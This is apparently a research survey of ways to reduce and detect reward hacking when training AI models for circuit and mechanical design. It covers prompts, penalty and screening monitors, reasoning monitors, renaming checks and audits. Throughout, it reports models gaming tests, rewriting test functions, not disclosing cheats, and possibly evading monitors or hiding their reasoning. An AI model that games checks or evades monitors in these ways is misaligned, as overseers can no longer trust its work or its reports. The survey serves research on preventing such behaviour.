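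Researchers would then measure misconduct on tasks increasingly unlike those used in training, starting with new circuits, then amplifiers and CAD parts, and finally ordinary conversation. They would need to ask the conversational questions in both plain and technical wording, since misconduct triggered only by technical wording might otherwise go unnoticed.

Cheating is harder to tell from honest error in circuit design than in a number puzzle, because a circuit that passes its tests and fails a proof may simply contain a mistake. Tasks in which a clear request contradicts the testbench would help separate the two, provided the model has a way to report the contradiction. The researchers could count how often the model follows the request, how often it follows the testbench without comment, and how often it reports the contradiction.

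Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Reliably distinguishing a 3% misconduct rate from a 1% rate takes roughly 770 trials per copy. Each condition also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same Olmo model gave such different results.

To test whether good habits carry over, researchers could give one copy of a model the ethical-advice training from *Teaching Claude Why*, leave another without it, and then train both on a SPICE reward with a loophole. Regular checks would show whether the first copy reports the loophole more often, and how long any difference lasts as training continues. Researchers could also adapt a method from Højmark and colleagues, who measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. Two copies would know that the customer needs a stable amplifier, but one would believe that the scorer checks stability and the other that it doesn't.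 Any difference between their designs would show how far each was working for the score.

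## Training and monitoring methods that reduce reward hacking without human labels

Engineers can't label every design a model produces in training, but several methods for reducing reward hacking don't need such labels. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on computer programs and logic puzzles, so we can still only infer their value for circuits and mechanical parts.

### Telling the model not to cheat

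The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried several instructions on a task where a model cheated in 80% of runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. "Please do not reward hack" brought it down to 70%, as did a paragraph explaining that the code would help Alzheimer's researchers. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. This was a single task, and models have changed a lot since.

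Newer results range from almost no effect to complete success. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on data-prediction tasks that contained an optional shortcut. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user, so an agent could look up that user's past results instead of predicting new ones. This raised the public score but failed on held-out data from new users. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

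An instruction worked much better when it settled a conflict between requirements. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Two Claude models never cheated, and the other five cheated in 65–100% of episodes. After the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no model cheated in 280 episodes. The original prompt had told agents to follow the specification but also that passing every test would get the work accepted, so some of the cheating may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority.

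Warnings about being watched gave mixed results. A note that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect in Ozer and Nti's experiment. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found a large effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had cheated on 22 of 60 tasks that contained an incorrect test. The number fell to 8 when the prompt mentioned an AI reviewer and to 6 when it included the sentence "This session is recorded". An instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced it to 1. Sonnet 5.5 was one of the two models that never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, so a rate measured in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

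Ordinary wording that could easily appear in a design brief can also make cheating more common. Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 44% (30 of 68) did after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

A company could easily tell its circuit agent to follow the specification when the testbench contradicts it, and to report the contradiction. But instructions can forbid only the exploits someone has thought of. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models not to use the specific exploit in each test. This reduced cheating in nearly every model but didn't eliminate it, and they point out that real users wouldn't know every exploit to name. For example, nobody would have thought to forbid the slivers in the solar-panel search. The model may also learn to ignore the instruction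 if training keeps rewarding an exploit. In CUDA-L1, prompts alone did not stop the timing exploits.

Asking the agent what it did can also expose cheating. When Ghosh requested a final report, Claude models disclosed the special case all 55 times they cheated. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheats. Other models may disclose less. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the three models that cheated clearly disclosed the conflict only 27% of the time, although their reasoning recognised it 95% of the time. A design company should therefore ask for a report, but a clean one does not prove that the agent did not cheat.

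### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

During training, a developer can add a monitor, a program that flags attempts that look like hacks. *Steering RL Training* compares several monitors on a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it learned to solve programming problems. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate each answer, and the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It found the exploit within about 100 steps in every run, and after training it hacked 79% of the time.

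The project used each monitor in two ways, to penalize flagged attempts and to screen them out. The penalty subtracted as many points as a correct answer earned. Screening removed the flagged attempt from its group, so it did not affect the update.

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two honest successes, one hack and five failures, and a success earns 1 point. If the monitor flags only the hack, GRPO, the training method described earlier, gives these advantages:

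| | Each honest success | The hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screening | +1.58 | No effect | −0.63 |

The penalty makes the hack less likely in future, whereas screening only stops training from making it more likely. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, even this penalty merely brings the hack level with the failures. All eight attempts then score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. To discourage hacks on such tasks, the penalty has to be larger than the reward. If the monitor catches a share d of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of other attempts, a hack earns less on average than an honest failure only when

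penalty > reward / (d − f)

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the penalty must be more than 1.25 times the reward. The project's penalty equaled the reward, and one of its runs with a 90% accurate monitor ended in heavy hacking, which the write-up attributes to the penalty being too small.

With a perfectly accurate monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. However, this monitor ran the complete test suite on every attempt, and a developer with that suite could have used it as the reward instead. The result shows that these interventions can work without harming performance, but a real monitor will be less accurate.

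Less accurate monitors often still prevented hacking, but the models learned less about coding. At equal accuracy, screening harmed coding performance slightly less than the penalty did. But screening was less reliable at preventing hacking, which rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Each combination had only three runs, so these comparisons are rough. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

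The project also tried two monitors that a developer could realistically use. The first was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only 80% accurate during training, but the model did not learn to hack in any run that combined the probe with a penalty. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer. It was about 50% accurate because it flagged many innocent attempts, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks. Penalizing the answers it flagged still protected against hacking but clearly reduced coding performance, while using it for screening failed in two of three runs.

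In the runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the Haiku monitor was worse at judging long answers. These runs were too few to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitor.

Either monitor would be harder to build for engineering design. The probe learned from examples that software had already sorted into hacks and honest answers, but sorting circuits may take a formal proof or an engineer. A language model would have to recognise a bad circuit, and it may understand the design no better than the engineer it is supposed to help. In that case, nobody could reliably measure d and f, so it would be unclear whether the penalty was large enough.

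### How many alarms are real

A monitor can be accurate on most designs and still produce mainly false alarms. Suppose a model submits 10,000 designs, of which 1%, or 100, are hacked. The monitor detects 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest designs. It raises 90 real alarms and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

If an engineer needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm, the 585 alarms take 195 hours, or about five working weeks, and ten hacked designs still go unnoticed. The monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real. The share of real alarms rises as hacking spreads, and would reach about 95% if half of the designs were hacked. The alarms are therefore least reliable early in training, when stopping the exploit would be easiest.

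Ghosh's monitor, another copy of Sonnet 5.5, did better than this example. It caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. At those rates, if 1% of designs were hacked, about 29% of alarms would be real. Even the five flags on honest runs identified real behaviour, such as attempts to install software from the internet. But the cheats were obvious special cases in short Python programs, which a language model reads easily. A faulty assumption in an amplifier simulation would be much harder to spot.

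A second check can filter the alarms. If another monitor had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain. Two language models are unlikely to be that independent, since they share gaps in their engineering knowledge. A detailed simulation provides new information. If each one took two hours, like the stent simulations described earlier, checking the 585 flagged designs would take 1,170 machine-hours, compared with 20,000 for all the designs.

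Language-model monitors add computation and delay. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that an extra judge or reward model uses memory and computing time throughout training. *VeriHarness* (2026), in which a model checks work from a copy of itself, uses ten attempts per task and adds waiting time. When a simulation takes hours, reading a design adds relatively little time, but simulating all ten attempts could take most of a day. A monitor that reads designs before simulation could save money by rejecting suspicious ones, but it would lack the simulation results that might reveal an exploit.

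### Monitoring how the model works

The Qwen team at Alibaba argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a good verifier must be practical to use at scale, reflect what people want, and remain reliable when models are optimised against it. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges check more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts do well on the last two criteria but are expensive. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier.

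Its monitor for programming tasks checks the agent's steps, including the commands it ran, the files it opened and the websites it visited. These steps can reveal copying that tests of the program would miss, since a program copied from the internet may be correct. Before the team added the monitor, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The monitor penalises attempts that match a list of suspicious patterns. An AI reviewer periodically inspects recent attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

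Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor supplied both the training penalty and these counts, so passes that used a shortcut it didn't detect would be counted as clean. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, which is expected if some of the earlier passes depended on cheating.

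This kind of monitor needs little knowledge of circuits. Without running more simulations, it could flag an agent that opens a hidden testbench, downloads a reference design or tells the timing software to ignore a slow path. But it would miss the solar-panel slivers, because the search produced them through the same edits as any legitimate design.

The Qwen team also used an AI judge to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that didn't match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. Circuit datasets have similar mismatches between prompts and testbenches, and this check would run once per task instead of once per attempt. The judge was less reliable at detecting mismatches than at spotting unclear instructions, and mismatches would probably be even harder to detect in hardware tasks.

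A monitor can also read the model's written reasoning. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, summarised by Ghosh, such a monitor caught 95% of the attempts using two known hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. Rogero notes that penalising the visible reasoning can teach a model to hide that reasoning while continuing to hack. In design work, a monitor can recognise a plan to fool the testbench even if it can't judge the circuit. But if a model exploits a simulator error by accident, its reasoning would contain no such plan.

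### Checking the same answer on a changed problem

Another approach changes the test in a way that shouldn't affect a sound answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model must find the rule that decides which trains go east. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "trains with a red car go east". A model can instead answer "train 0 goes east", and a verifier that checks only the directions will accept it.

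To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and check the original answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list of train names fails. The method needs neither human labels nor access to the model's reasoning. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the ordinary check and failed after the renaming, while GPT-5 gave only 4. Models without RLVR gave none. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also gave none, so this training doesn't always teach the shortcut. Olmo 3.1, with longer RLVR training, gave 13.

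Helff and colleagues trained two copies of an Olmo model with different verifiers. With the ordinary verifier, the model's score began to exceed its score on renamed puzzles at around step 250, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, almost no gap appeared.

This method seems well suited to engineering, where many changes shouldn't affect the result. Rotating a bracket and its loads together doesn't change the real stress, so if the calculated stress changes a lot when the part sits differently on the simulation mesh, the design may be exploiting the mesh. Similarly, swapping an adder's two inputs shouldn't change the sum. An engineer can choose these tests without knowing how the design works, as long as they know which changes are harmless.

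The method can't reveal an effect that the simulator always leaves out. Floating solar panels would pass wherever they were placed, because no version of the simulation included gravity. Each changed version also needs another simulation, so adding one would double the time a two-hour test takes. Engineers could limit the extra time by applying the method only to the highest-scoring designs, where exploits are most likely.

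Developers can look for faults in the verifier before they train anything. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, or feeding it many varied, deliberately wrong answers to see whether it accepts any. Mutation testing, described earlier, does much the same for a circuit's testbench. The added work is modest because a team does this once per verifier, whereas patching a simulator after each search also wastes the compute used in the failed search.

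### Predicting when hacking will take over

A gap in a verifier doesn't always lead to widespread hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, training tolerates a verifier that is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any hacking comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies the verifier's errors. The kind of error may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can't learn to exploit errors that occur at random. Simulator faults usually follow a pattern, so the second account seems more relevant to engineering design.

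Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict when hacking will take over, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. For each training problem, their program tracks how likely an attempt is to be correct, a hack or something else. It updates these tendencies after every simulated step:

new tendency ∝ α × old tendency + β

α describes how training strengthens or weakens what the model already does, and β adds new effects, including those that spread from one problem to another. The program learns both from a few real training runs, then simulates other training plans.

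After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the program predicted the typical takeover step for eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median error was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary widely.

Deng and colleagues used the predictions to choose the order of the training problems. Compared with four ordinary orders, the chosen orders delayed the point at which hacking took over by 96.6%, and the models solved slightly more problems without hacking before that point. Hacking tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems or sampled more attempts per problem. A model's initial hacking rate was not enough to predict the takeover.

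Delaying hacking gives a developer time to stop training before hacking becomes dominant. But the method needs a way to detect hacks in the reference runs, and it covers only new plans that draw on the same problems. For circuits, a team could leave a known gap in the testbench and use a proof tool to identify the hacks, but it would learn little about exploits that nobody has discovered.

Slow simulation is a further obstacle. Deng and colleagues' dataset averages about 59,000 attempts per run. Ten such runs would take about a week on a single processor core with a one-second testbench, but about 136 years on one machine with a two-hour structural simulation. A mechanical-design team would have to use a much faster surrogate model, and the prediction would then be about hacking the surrogate.

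### Audits that replace some of the human labels

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its mathematical setting, even the complete training record does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The paper's proposed correction uses audits to determine whether some of the answers are correct. It reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple simulated decision problems.

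In engineering, a proof tool, a more detailed simulation or a physical test could carry out some of these audits instead of a person. Auditing a random 1% of the attempts in a run of 59,000, with a two-hour simulation for each, would take about 1,200 machine-hours, or 12 hours on 100 machines. If 1% of the attempts were hacked, that sample would contain only about six hacks, so the team might miss a rare exploit.

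Even a thorough audit is subject to the faults of the tool it uses. If audit results influence training, the final held-out check also has to use a different test from the audit.
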